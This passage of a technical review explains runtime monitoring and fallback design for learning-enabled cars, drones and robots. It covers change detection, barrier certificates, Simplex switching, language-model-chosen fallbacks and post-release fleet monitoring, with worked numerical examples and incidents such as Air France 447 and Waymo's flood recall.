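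The delay also depends on how long the system ran normally before the change. While the error rate is 1 percent, the logarithm of the score falls by about 0.0092 per observation. After 10,000 normal observations the score is around 10⁻⁴⁰, and it takes about 7,400 observations at the higher error rate to reach 100. By then the car has made about 220 errors since the change, compared with 10 if the change had come at the start.

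One remedy is CUSUM, a 1954 procedure that resets the score whenever it falls below its starting value. Liu and colleagues point out that guarantees for such methods generally concern the average time before a false alarm, so a method can meet them even if it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

Their own method divides the gambler's initial money among many starting times. Each share stays out of the betting until its starting time, so a share that starts just after the change has lost nothing. The shares add up to one unit, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total. But each share is small, so if the change comes after *t*₀ normal observations, the logarithm of the score has to grow by an extra ln *t*₀, plus a smaller term. In the example, ln 10,000 is 9.2, and if we ignore the smaller term, the alarm would come at about 1,050 observations instead of 7,400. Liu and colleagues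 prove that any method with a lifelong limit on false alarms has a delay that grows in this way.

Tests of the method used synthetic data and deliberately corrupted photographs. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, the method detected changes two to five times faster than earlier monitors of the same kind.

Slow change can also contaminate the data a monitor uses for comparison. Some monitors rank each new observation among all the earlier ones, so if haze builds up gradually, hazy images join the comparison set and haze starts to look normal. Liu and colleagues instead compare every observation with a fixed reference set and allow for the set's limited size.

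### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

The same kind of score can test a claim about a controller's future safety. A barrier certificate is a function *B* that assigns a nonnegative number to every state a machine can be in. Its value must be at least 1 in every unsafe state. From any safe state, the expected value of *B* at the next step must be no higher than its current value. If these conditions hold, a machine that starts in state *x*₀ has at most a *B*(*x*₀) chance of ever becoming unsafe, for the same reason that the gambler rarely reaches 100. For example, a robot arm that starts where *B* is 0.05 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever leaving its permitted workspace. Engineers also use barrier functions to block dangerous actions, but a certificate only supports a claim about how the controller will behave.

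If developers train *B* on recorded runs, its expected value may rise in states that the data didn't cover, or once wear changes how the machine responds. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for this problem. After each step, the monitor multiplies a score by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in *B* and λ is the size of a bet that *B* will rise. If λ is 5, a rise in *B* from 0.10 to 0.12 gives a multiplier of 1.1, and a fall to 0.08 gives 0.9. The monitor sets λ before the next state is known. It makes λ larger when *B* has been climbing steadily and zero when *B* has recently been falling, which avoids much of the drop in the score that a fixed λ causes during a normal period.

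As long as the certificate is valid, the chance of an alarm in any one run is at most α, no matter when someone reads the score. The score restarts with each run, so 100 runs with α at 5 percent could produce five false alarms on average. The monitor isn't guaranteed to detect an invalid certificate or warn of an accident. A machine can move towards danger without triggering an alarm if its movements remain consistent with *B*.

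The researchers first simulated two simple systems with valid certificates, with the monitor set to require stronger evidence early in a run. The highest false alarm rate from any of the 1,000 starting states was 0.1 percent, below the limit of 5 percent. They then disturbed one of the systems partway through each run, which made its certificate invalid. The alarm rate exceeded 5 percent for 80 percent of the starting states, compared with 18 percent for a simpler monitor that tracks the value of *B* directly. The monitor raised an alarm in about 47 percent of the disturbed runs. These alarms correctly indicated that the certificate was invalid, but an operator would probably consider them false because none of the disturbed runs became unsafe.

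Cao, Wu and colleagues ran a more realistic test on a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5. They introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 90 to 180 degrees or pushing its hand with a constant force, and locked the arm's brakes when the monitor raised an alarm. This stop reduced the number of faulty runs in which the arm left its workspace from 83 of 180 to 19. The monitor raised no alarms in the 30 runs without a fault, but with so few runs, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 percent.

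To get these results, the researchers lowered the alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 percent. With the standard threshold, the arm left its workspace in 40 runs. Even with the lower threshold, the monitor was too slow for some faults because the arm left its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds. The monitor also received the exact position of every joint and object from the simulator, while a real robot would have to estimate the objects' positions from its sensors.

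### Conformal prediction and moving thresholds

Conformal prediction can set a safety margin around a forecast as well as an alarm threshold for single inputs. Suppose a developer has 999 past errors in a car's predictions of where other vehicles will be, and wants a margin that new errors will exceed at most 10 percent of the time. The developer uses the 900th smallest error, say 1.4 m, as the margin. The planner then keeps the car more than 1.4 m from each predicted position. As with alarm thresholds, the guarantee holds only if the next error is exchangeable with the old ones.

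Slow change breaks this assumption, because later errors tend to be larger than earlier ones. If errors are normally distributed around zero and exceed a margin 10 percent of the time, they will exceed it 27 percent of the time once their spread grows by half.

An adaptive version moves the threshold as results come in. Cao, Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, whose method adjusts the percentile used to choose the margin. A simple variant adjusts the margin itself. For a target miss rate of 10 percent, it might widen the margin by 9 cm after each miss and narrow it by 1 cm after each success. The margin then stays level over time only if one prediction in ten misses. When errors grow, misses become more common and the margin widens until the miss rate returns to 10 percent.

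This works without exchangeability. The margin grows by 9 cm after each miss and shrinks by 1 cm after every other prediction, so after *T* predictions with *m* misses it has changed by 10*m* − *T* centimetres. If it always stays between 0 and 3 m, the change can't exceed 300 cm in either direction, so 1,000 predictions must include between 70 and 130 misses.

However, this limits only the long-run average. A car's predictions could miss many times in a row in fog, and overly wide margins in clear weather could make up for those misses. The method also needs prompt feedback on whether each prediction missed. That feedback is easy to get when predicting where a visible vehicle will be in one second, but much harder to get for an object that the car never detected.

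### When the controller changes the traffic

Installing a new safety margin can make the data used to calculate it obsolete. Suppose a developer calculates the margin from recordings of a car whose planner doesn't allow for prediction errors, then installs a planner that allows for them. The car now gives way earlier, and other drivers go where they would previously have waited, so the recorded errors no longer reflect the traffic around the car. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift because it comes from a change in the system's own controller.

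Simulations of vehicles that had to cross each other's paths compared a margin calculated once with margins recalculated in rounds. With three vehicles and a target of 10 percent, the margin calculated once failed to cover 40.4 percent of positions. With two vehicles and a target of 15 percent, it failed to cover only 0.3 percent, because it was far too wide. The vehicle using that margin took detours or got stuck, and reached its goal without a collision in 90.5 percent of runs. A developer therefore can't fix the problem just by adding extra margin, since the original may already be too wide.

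In each round of Binny and Dixit's method, the vehicles drive with the current margin, the developer records 250 new interactions, and the margin moves most of the way to the newly calculated value. The rounds continue until the margin barely changes. The margin settles if the other vehicles respond weakly enough to changes in it. For example, if a 1 m change in the margin changes the traffic enough to shift the next calculated value by 0.5 m, the distance from the stable value halves each round. If the shift is more than 1 m, the margin may never settle.

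With three vehicles, recalculating the margin in rounds cut the failures from 40.4 to 11.0 percent, still slightly above the target. Also retraining the prediction model in each round cut them to 7.1 percent. With retraining, the vehicles had no collisions and succeeded in 97 percent of runs, compared with 88.5 percent when the margin was calculated only once. But when Binny and Dixit ran extra rounds without retraining, the margins started to change again.

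The simulated vehicles all used similar planners and reacted immediately. Human drivers differ more from one another and may take weeks to learn how a new kind of car behaves. Each round on a public road would also expose people to a margin that the developer already suspects is wrong.

### When the right answer arrives late or never

A monitor that counts errors must be able to detect when the system has made one. If a car fails to detect a motorcycle, its own list of objects doesn't show the mistake, and a person may not find it in the recording until days later.

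Developers can monitor the inputs in the meantime. But Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a shift in the inputs doesn't show how the model is affected. They propose reproducing the shift in older data with known answers and measuring the model's performance there. This requires knowing the cause of the shift, because a real change in the population and a fault in the data processing can produce the same one.

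Another option is to supplement a few human labels with many from a second model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to correct the second model's bias. Suppose the second model labels 10,000 recent images, and by those labels the system is wrong 2 percent of the time. People and the second model then both label another 200 images. The system is wrong on six of them (3 percent) by the human labels, but on only three (1.5 percent) by the second model's. The second model's labels appear to understate the error rate by 1.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 3.5 percent.

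The correction is right on average no matter how poor the second model is. But the method raises an alarm based on the average error rate since monitoring began, so it also responds slowly to late changes. If the error rate is 1 percent for 10,000 steps and then rises to 3 percent, the average takes another 10,000 steps to reach 2 percent.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift2Act, a system that makes continued operation depend on recent labels. Drift2Act tracks signals that need no labels, such as the model's confidence, and also requests labels for up to 64 inputs chosen at random from a window of 1,024 recent ones. The labels arrive 50 steps late. Drift2Act uses them to calculate an upper limit on the recent error rate. If the limit exceeds 20 percent, it starts passing inputs to a person or another fallback, and schedules retraining or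 a return to an earlier version. Having fewer labels raises the limit, so missing labels make Drift2Act more cautious, whereas they would delay the alarm in a monitor that waits for evidence of harm.

The main tests used image classification. Lamaakal and colleagues report that, on tissue images from a series of hospitals, Drift2Act had no steps with an error rate above 20 percent, compared with 46 for a system that only raised alarms and seven for Drift2Act without the upper limit. They also report that Drift2Act recovered in 62 steps after a change, compared with 210 for the alarm-only system. When they doubled the label delay to 100 steps, Drift2Act's recovery time rose to 78 steps.

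These results conflict with the paper's definitions. Recovery time runs from the change until the error rate is at or below 20 percent, so a system that never exceeds 20 percent should have a recovery time of zero. The upper limit is also hard to reconcile with the results. It equals the error rate among the labelled inputs plus a margin for chance, which is about 30 percentage points with 64 labels. Even if the model got all 64 right, the limit would exceed 20 percent and Drift2Act would hand over its inputs. To bring the limit below 20 percent, the model would have to classify about 170 labelled inputs without error. The reported figures are therefore weak evidence that the method works, though requiring recent evidence of safety is still reasonable.

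It would also be harder to apply to a moving vehicle. A classifier can send a difficult tissue image to a pathologist, but a car can't wait for someone to label a camera frame.

Both Drift2Act and the method of Zhang, Cai and colleagues need human labels for a random sample of inputs. If reviewers check only recordings with hard braking, they will miss times when a car passed close to a pedestrian it never detected. Random checks avoid this bias but take a lot of work. If the car makes such an error in one scene out of 10,000, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 scenes for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

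## What should the system do after an alarm?

After an alarm, a moving car needs a fallback, which is a simpler behaviour or controller that can take over within seconds. The fallback might be a human driver or software that stops the car. The distance the car travels before it stops determines which of them can work.

### The time budget

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) enters fog with 100 m visibility. Its monitor takes 0.5 s to raise an alarm, during which the car covers 15 m. If the fallback is a human driver who needs 4 s to take over, the car covers another 120 m. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 m, which brings the total to 210 m. If software brakes as soon as the alarm sounds, the total is 90 m, which is within the visible distance.

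If a truck has stopped 100 m ahead, the automatic stop halts the car 10 m short of it. With the handover, the car hits the truck at full speed, because it needs 135 m before the driver touches the brake. A handover would prevent the crash in this fog only if the car were travelling at about 61 km/h or less.

The automatic stop also has little margin. It would fail if detection took 0.9 s instead of 0.5 s, or if a wet road limited braking to 4 m/s², which would raise the stopping distance to about 128 m. The car therefore needs to slow down as visibility falls, without waiting for an alarm.

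### Air France Flight 447

A handover also depends on whether the person can work out what has gone wrong. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. As on Qantas Flight 72, no machine learning was involved. The French air accident investigation authority BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) explains that ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, so two copilots had to fly the aircraft.

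The pilots had to take over because the airspeed readings they would normally have used to fly were inconsistent. The computers had detected this, but no message in the cockpit made it clear. The flight controls had also switched to a mode without protection against an excessive angle of attack. Within a minute, inappropriate control inputs had taken the aircraft outside the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. The airspeed displays were wrong for at most about 61 seconds, but the aircraft went into a stall that lasted until it hit the sea, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

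The crew of Flight 447 had a suitable procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is to set the aircraft's pitch and engine thrust without relying on an airspeed reading. Neither copilot called for it, and neither had practised it in flight at high altitude. According to BEA, other crews had also repeatedly failed to apply the procedure, and nobody had identified and corrected the problem. The four seconds in the time budget cover taking hold of the controls and leave no time for a diagnosis, which the crew never reached.

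### Simplex switching

The system can instead hand control to software simple enough to verify. In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, a capable but unverified controller normally runs the machine. A monitor watches the machine's state and switches to a simple, verified controller when the machine nears an unsafe state. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first used the design to test new controllers safely, and that they must work out the switching rule separately for each system.

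The system must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 20 m/s, and the simple controller brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs 20² ÷ 12 = 33.3 m to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s, it must also allow for what the learned controller could do before the next check. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for 0.1 s would move the car 2.0 m closer and raise its braking distance to 34.0 m, so the monitor has to switch when the stopped vehicle is still 36 m away.

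The more conservative the proof, the earlier the system switches to the simple controller. If engineers can verify braking of only 3 m/s², the switching distance rises to 70 m, and the simple controller will often take over while the learned one is working well. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) says the main limit on Simplex is that how freely the learned controller can operate depends on how large a region engineers can certify for the simple one.

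No short formula gives that region for a walking robot. A slipping foot and a firm step can look almost identical at the moment of contact but lead to different outcomes. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a network to estimate whether a humanoid's balancing controller could bring it back to a stable stance within three seconds. They trained a second controller to push the simulated robot into unfamiliar states from which it could probably still recover, and then let the balancing controller try. They didn't place the robot in random poses because its body would often overlap the ground and corrupt the physics.

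The monitor hands over control if recovery looks doubtful or the network is too uncertain about the current state. Feng and colleagues tested it with a walking controller in simulation and on a physical robot. Treating unfamiliar states as unrecoverable is cautious, but the robot may stop walking in situations it could have handled.

### The cost of a cautious fallback

Perception Simplex applies the same idea to missed obstacles. A conventional lidar algorithm checks whether the learned system has missed an obstacle and, if so, stops the car. Engineers can prove that the algorithm will detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. For example, if *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 m, the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle 1 m high within 80 m. That distance limits how fast the car can safely go.

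*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested this fallback in a driving simulator by making the learned system miss a parked obstacle. The car hit an obstacle in its lane in all ten runs without the fallback and never hit one with it. However, the car never finished the route with the fallback, because the researchers ended each run once the car had stopped.

The fallback braked unnecessarily when the obstacle was in the next lane. The learned system alone finished every run safely, but with the fallback the car finished only 10 percent, because the lidar algorithm had no information about the lanes. Bansal and colleagues then supplied the algorithm with the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries, so the car could ease off the accelerator instead of braking for obstacles outside its lane. The car finished 70 percent of the runs, still without a collision.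 In a separate simulator, they sent the missed obstacle's position back to the planner before resorting to a stop, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

A fallback that uses the lane estimate is vulnerable to lane errors. Suppose a lane error makes the car drive dangerously 20 percent of the time, an uncorrected obstacle error does so 90 percent of the time, and a lane error makes that fallback fail half the time. If both errors occur together, Bansal and colleagues' formulas give a 20 percent chance of dangerous driving with the original fallback, 56 percent with the one that uses lane data, and 92 percent with no fallback.

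The guarantee doesn't cover simultaneous errors in the lane and obstacle estimates, on the grounds that a car needs correct lane estimates to drive safely anyway. But both estimates come from the same cameras and lidar, so fog could cause both errors at once. The guarantee also assumes that no sensor fails and that every obstacle is either still or moving away from the car.

### Barrier function filters

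Simplex replaces the learned controller's command completely. A barrier function filter changes it only as much as safety requires. Engineers define a function *h* of the machine's state that is zero or more when the state is safe, and the filter accepts only actions that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant. The closer *h* gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall. It follows that *h* can't drop below its starting value times e^(−α*t*), which never reaches zero.

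For a car approaching a stopped vehicle at distance *d* and speed *v*, engineers could set *h* = *d* − *v*²/12, the distance left over after braking at 6 m/s². The condition then limits the car's acceleration to

6 × (α*h*/*v* − 1).

If α is 1 per second and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, then at 60 m *h* is 26.7 m and the car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At 50 m, it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and when *h* reaches zero, it must brake at the full 6 m/s². The car can't brake that hard on ice, so the guarantee fails.

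A larger α lets the learned controller continue for longer but makes the filter more sensitive to noise. With α at 10, a 0.5 m fluctuation in the measured distance changes the limit by 1.5 m/s². Jäger and colleagues call chattering, in which commands jump rapidly back and forth, the characteristic weakness of such filters.

### When the state estimate is wrong

Simplex and barrier filters both calculate what is safe from an estimate of the machine's state, and that estimate may be wrong when sensors conflict. In the earlier example, a camera put an obstacle at 40 m, a radar put it at 60 m, and the fused estimate was 58.8 m. If the camera is right, the car should brake at 4 m/s² or more, but a barrier filter using the fused estimate will let it accelerate at up to 1.6 m/s².

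The same error affects the Simplex monitor. If the estimate stays 18.8 m too high, the monitor switches to the verified controller when the estimate is 36 m but the obstacle is only 17.2 m away. The controller then brakes as designed, and the car hits the obstacle at about 50 km/h.

If engineers know the largest possible error, they can subtract it from the estimated distance. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tests a more elaborate version, which uses earlier data to estimate the range of true states that could have produced the current perception output. The controllers kept all 54 simulated drives safe when they received the true state, but only nine when they relied on the learned perception module. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe drives safe. It failed in the other 12 because the true state fell outside the estimated range, which the method assumes will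 not happen.

### Planning a fallback in advance

A fallback can also work without the unreliable estimate, as the airspeed procedure does. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a general method for this. The method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first and then plans again.

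At every step, their controller makes two plans. The normal plan uses the learned perception system. The fallback plan uses only measurements that the researchers assume will stay accurate, such as speed, and it must end in a recovery region, where the machine can stay safe without perception. For a delivery drone, this might be the ground in an empty field. Both plans must begin with the same action, so the machine can still follow the rest of the fallback plan if an alarm comes after that action. If no such pair of plans exists, the machine must not continue as it was.

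In a simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. The controller being tested slowed the drone and let it cross only after finding a fallback plan that reached the far side. A comparison controller looked for a fallback only after the vision system had failed, and the drone crash-landed on the road. The simulation used a simplified drone and a perfect failure detector, so it tested only the planning.

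The researchers also tested the detector on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to taxi along a runway. They had trained its perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, and heavy rain or snow degraded its estimates. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They recorded 100 runs with known errors and used conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold. This limits the chance of missing a perception failure to at most δ + 1/(*n* + 1), where δ is a tolerance the engineers choose and *n* is the number of recorded failures. For example, with δ at 5 percent and 99 failures, the limit is 6 percent.

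With the limit at 10 percent, the aircraft never left the runway in the tests. More than 80 percent of the runs that ended in a stop would otherwise have gone off it. The limit is guaranteed only if the new runs resemble the recorded ones. If they don't, it grows by the total variation distance between the distributions of failures in the recorded and new runs. The controller also can't return to normal operation after an alarm.

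### Choosing a fallback with a language model

In Sinha and colleagues' method, someone must specify the recovery region. Later systems use large language models and vision-language models to find one. Hodge and colleagues describe AESOP, which compares the current situation with past experience and uses a language model to choose a fallback from a set of options.

A large model may take too long to answer in an emergency, so FORTRESS, a system described in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), queries its models during normal operation. A vision-language model marks possible landing places, such as flat roofs, and a language model lists general dangers, such as high temperature or being near people. When an alarm comes, a fast planner looks for a path to one of the stored places, avoiding anything whose description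 is too similar to a listed danger.

On a drone, finding the places took an average of 5.8 s, while planning the path after an alarm took 1.3 s. A drone that can hover may have time for that planning, but the car in fog would travel another 38 m in those 1.3 s, raising its automatic stopping distance from 90 to 128 m.

How accurately the system recognizes danger also varies with the model it uses. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe scenes) was 90 percent with one text-comparison model but 66 percent with another. Ganai and colleagues leave moving goals, such as a gap in traffic, to future work.

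*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) gives the model less freedom. After an alarm, a vision-language model chooses from numbered manoeuvres drawn on an image from a ship. If its answer is invalid or no manoeuvre is feasible, the ship holds its position. This design treats the model as an adviser, as Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues recommend in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). They propose a Simplex design in which a verified controller can always take over.

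### When slowing or stopping is unsafe

Every fallback must end in a safe state. An aircraft on a runway can usually stop, and a drone may be able to land. But a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a rear-end crash, and one that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than before. Slowing down instead sometimes has the disadvantages of both stopping and carrying on.

Waymo's flood recall is an example of a system detecting a danger but responding wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's recall document, entering such water can cause a loss of control. A better detector alone wouldn't have prevented this, since the car had already recognised the danger.

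The same day, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The final remedy was still under development on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). In most cases, cars that avoid likely floods don't need a good response to one, but they would still need it if a burst water main flooded a road on a dry day.

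### When many cars need help at once

A fallback that works for one car can fail when many cars use it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request remote confirmation before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, but that a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

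A backlog of requests can grow quickly. Suppose 30 remote staff each handle one request a minute, and the fleet normally sends ten a minute. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 30 cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 20 minutes to reach the front. Waymo has not said how many requests it received or how long its cars waited.

The power cut was a common-cause failure, because it made many cars need help from the same limited staff at once. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, and warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake or fire. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

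Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". That seems right for any single car, since requesting help is a reasonable response to uncertainty. But the fleet's operator had no adequate plan for handling thousands of requests in one afternoon.

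Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue for human checks, but it also removes some of those checks, so it is safe only if they rarely caught a mistake. A car also needs a rule for when a request for a check goes unanswered, such as waiting 30 seconds and then pulling over at the first clear kerb.

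### Adapting instead of falling back

A fallback gives up some or all of the machine's task. The controller can instead correct itself while it runs. L1 adaptive control does this when a machine's response to commands changes. It compares the motion a model predicts with the motion sensors measure, treats the difference as a disturbance, and adds a filtered correction to the command. For example, if a crosswind pushes a drone to the left, the correction pushes it back to the right.

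Engineers have flown L1 controllers on a NASA subscale airliner, a Learjet and several drones. *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) extends the method to systems with random disturbances. It guarantees a limit on how far the probability distribution of the machine's states can move from the one its designers planned for. The limit is on the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If that average is 0.1 m, states from the two distributions can be paired so that at most 10 percent of pairs differ by more than 1 m. A planner can use the limit to leave enough room around obstacles.

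The earlier flights did not test this new guarantee. The correction also relies on measurements of the machine's motion. If a position sensor's readings slowly drift to the left, the controller may steer a car to the right even though it was driving straight.

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller designed to handle faulty sensors. The controller is a group of neural networks, each of which receives a different random subset of the sensor readings. Each network outputs an action and an estimate of its uncertainty, and the system combines the actions, giving more weight to those with lower uncertainty. After every step, the system trains every network towards the combined action as if it were the correct answer, so no human has to supply labels.

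In one test, researchers shifted the reading of a leg joint on a simulated four-legged robot, and the robot could no longer walk. Groups of networks that each saw about 50 or 70 percent of the readings recovered close to their original performance over 100 practice episodes. A group whose networks saw all the readings did not recover, and neither did any group with the training switched off. When a sensor failed completely, the recovery was only partial. The researchers ran three random seeds for each model in the first test, and they have not tried the method on a physical robot or with several kinds of sensor fault at once. The simulated robot could also fall safely while it learned, but a car on a public road can't safely fail 100 times for practice.

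### When the combined answer is wrong

The method works if enough networks don't depend on the faulty reading. Suppose there are five networks, and each has a 50 percent chance of receiving any given sensor's reading. If one sensor fails, the chance that at least one network is unaffected is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 percent. If three sensors fail together, a network is unaffected only if it receives none of their readings, and the chance of having at least one such network falls to 49 percent. An unaffected network must still outweigh the others.

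It may not, because the weights depend on the networks' estimates of their uncertainty. Lemmel and colleagues expect these estimates to be high when a network's output is unreliable, but an unfamiliar input can make a network more confident. For example, an overturned trailer can have this effect on an image classifier.

One wrong network can skew the combined answer even when all the others are right. The published formula combines the networks' proposals one after another, and if all the networks are equally confident, each new one gets as much weight as all the previous ones together. If four networks propose steering straight ahead and the fifth and last proposes 10 degrees to the left, the combined answer is 5 degrees to the left. Lemmel and colleagues acknowledge that the order matters and leave other orders to future work.

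In this simplified case, if all five networks then learn at the same rate during training, they gradually converge on 5 degrees, and the four that were right become wrong. Their disagreement also disappears, so a monitor that measured it would raise an alarm at the start but not after enough training.

Developers can limit the damage by keeping a frozen copy of the original controller and a specification monitor that doesn't learn from the combined answer. If the adapted controller breaks a written requirement, the system can switch to a verified fallback. Comparing the adapted controller with the frozen copy is less conclusive. The copy still depends on the faulty sensor, so a large difference between them could mean that the adaptation worked or that it went wrong.

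## How can failures be found across a fleet after release?

A developer can test a controller, its monitors and its fallback before release, but no practical amount of testing can show that dangerous failures are as rare as they need to be. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is then e^(−λ*n*). If a test ends without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

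λ = −ln 0.05 ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 1,000 hours without a failure, engineers can claim only that the failure rate is below about one in 333 hours. To support a rate of one in a billion hours, the aviation figure for a single catastrophic failure condition, they need about three billion failure-free hours. Rivers puts Waymo's driverless fleet at 4,488 vehicles, which would take 76 years to reach that total if they all drove day and night. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

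The calculation also assumes that the software, roads and traffic stay the same for the whole period. After each update, the earlier hours count only if engineers can argue that the change didn't affect the failure in question.

Simulation can shorten the test by making dangerous situations more common than they are on the road. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, describes correcting for this by giving each simulated situation *s* a weight of P(*s*) ÷ Q(*s*), where P is its probability in normal operation and Q its probability in the simulation. Suppose a vehicle cuts in closely in one road scene in 10,000 but in half the simulated scenes. Each simulated cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. If the controller crashes in 1 percent of the simulated cut-ins, they add 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.0002 to the estimated crash rate, or one crash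 per million road scenes.

In Dietterich's example of a runway detector, a guided search of this kind put 57.2 percent of its samples in regions where the detector fails, compared with 0.6 percent for ordinary random sampling. But the risk estimate depends on P, which comes from past operation. If cut-ins become three times as common, their contribution to the risk triples, and a situation missing from the simulator adds nothing to the estimate. Developers therefore also need field monitoring, the collection and analysis of data on how systems behave across the fleet after release.

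### Signals that can move before accidents

Crashes are too rare to be the only evidence. Developers can also count more frequent events that may precede them, but a software update can change these counts without making the cars safer.

| Indicator | What a rise can reveal | What it misses | How an update can shift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor disagreement | A misaligned sensor, or a kind of object that one sensor handles badly | Objects that every sensor misses | New fusion software treats different gaps as conflicts |
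| Monitor alarms | Unfamiliar or worsening conditions | Familiar scenes in which the controller pursues the wrong goal | Engineers raise the alarm threshold |
| Human overrides | Behaviour that a driver or remote assistant distrusted | Dangers that nobody noticed in time | The car asks for help less often |
| Near misses | Conflicts that almost ended in a crash | Road users whom the car never detected | A new predictor changes the estimated time to a collision |
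| Broken requirements | Violations such as passing a stop arm | Requirements that nobody wrote down | New perception software changes the measurements |
| Departures from the operating domain | Weak weather or map restrictions | Departures that the car failed to recognise | The developer redefines the domain |

Suppose a fleet raises 500 alarms a week, and the number falls to 200 after an update. The cars may be encountering fewer unfamiliar scenes, or the new detector may be less sensitive. Engineers can tell which by running the old detector on a week of recordings made after the update. If it raises 480 alarms, conditions have barely changed and the new detector accounts for nearly all of the drop. Weekly totals alone can't separate the two explanations, so the company needs to keep old software versions and raw sensor data.

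### Near misses and continual redesign

Dietterich recommends tracking the numbers of anomalies and near misses, an idea he takes from a 1999 paper on high-reliability organizations by Karl Weick and two colleagues. For known hazards, this is fairly simple. Designers put a safety margin around each dangerous state, such as being too close to another object, and the car records every time it enters the margin.

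Some near misses leave no such record. In Dietterich's example, a car must stay at least 2 m from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, so the car measures a distance of more than 2 m and records nothing unusual. He calls this a counterfactual near miss, because the car would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had not moved.

To count such events, software has to estimate what would have happened without the evasive action. If a pedestrian was 0.5 m from the car's path and jumped back 2 m, the measured gap is 2.5 m, but it would have been 0.5 m without the jump. Dietterich cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality as the formal basis for this calculation. In practice, the estimate depends on a model of human behaviour, because the pedestrian might have stepped back anyway after noticing a friend across the street.

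Near misses also predict crashes only if the two have similar causes. A fleet could log thousands of tight passes at low speed on narrow streets, while its serious crashes involved motorcycles that the cars never detected. Reducing tight passes would then lower the near-miss count without making the serious crashes less likely.

Dietterich treats these signals as inputs to a design process that never ends. He draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson's view of safety as a control problem, in which the companies that build and run the system and the government that regulates it are part of the controller. They must correct for disturbances such as unfamiliar hazards and budget cuts. Following the safety researcher David Woods, he wants developers to stay "poised to adapt" by keeping the whole design process ready to resume, so that they can revise an earlier choice when a new hazard appears.

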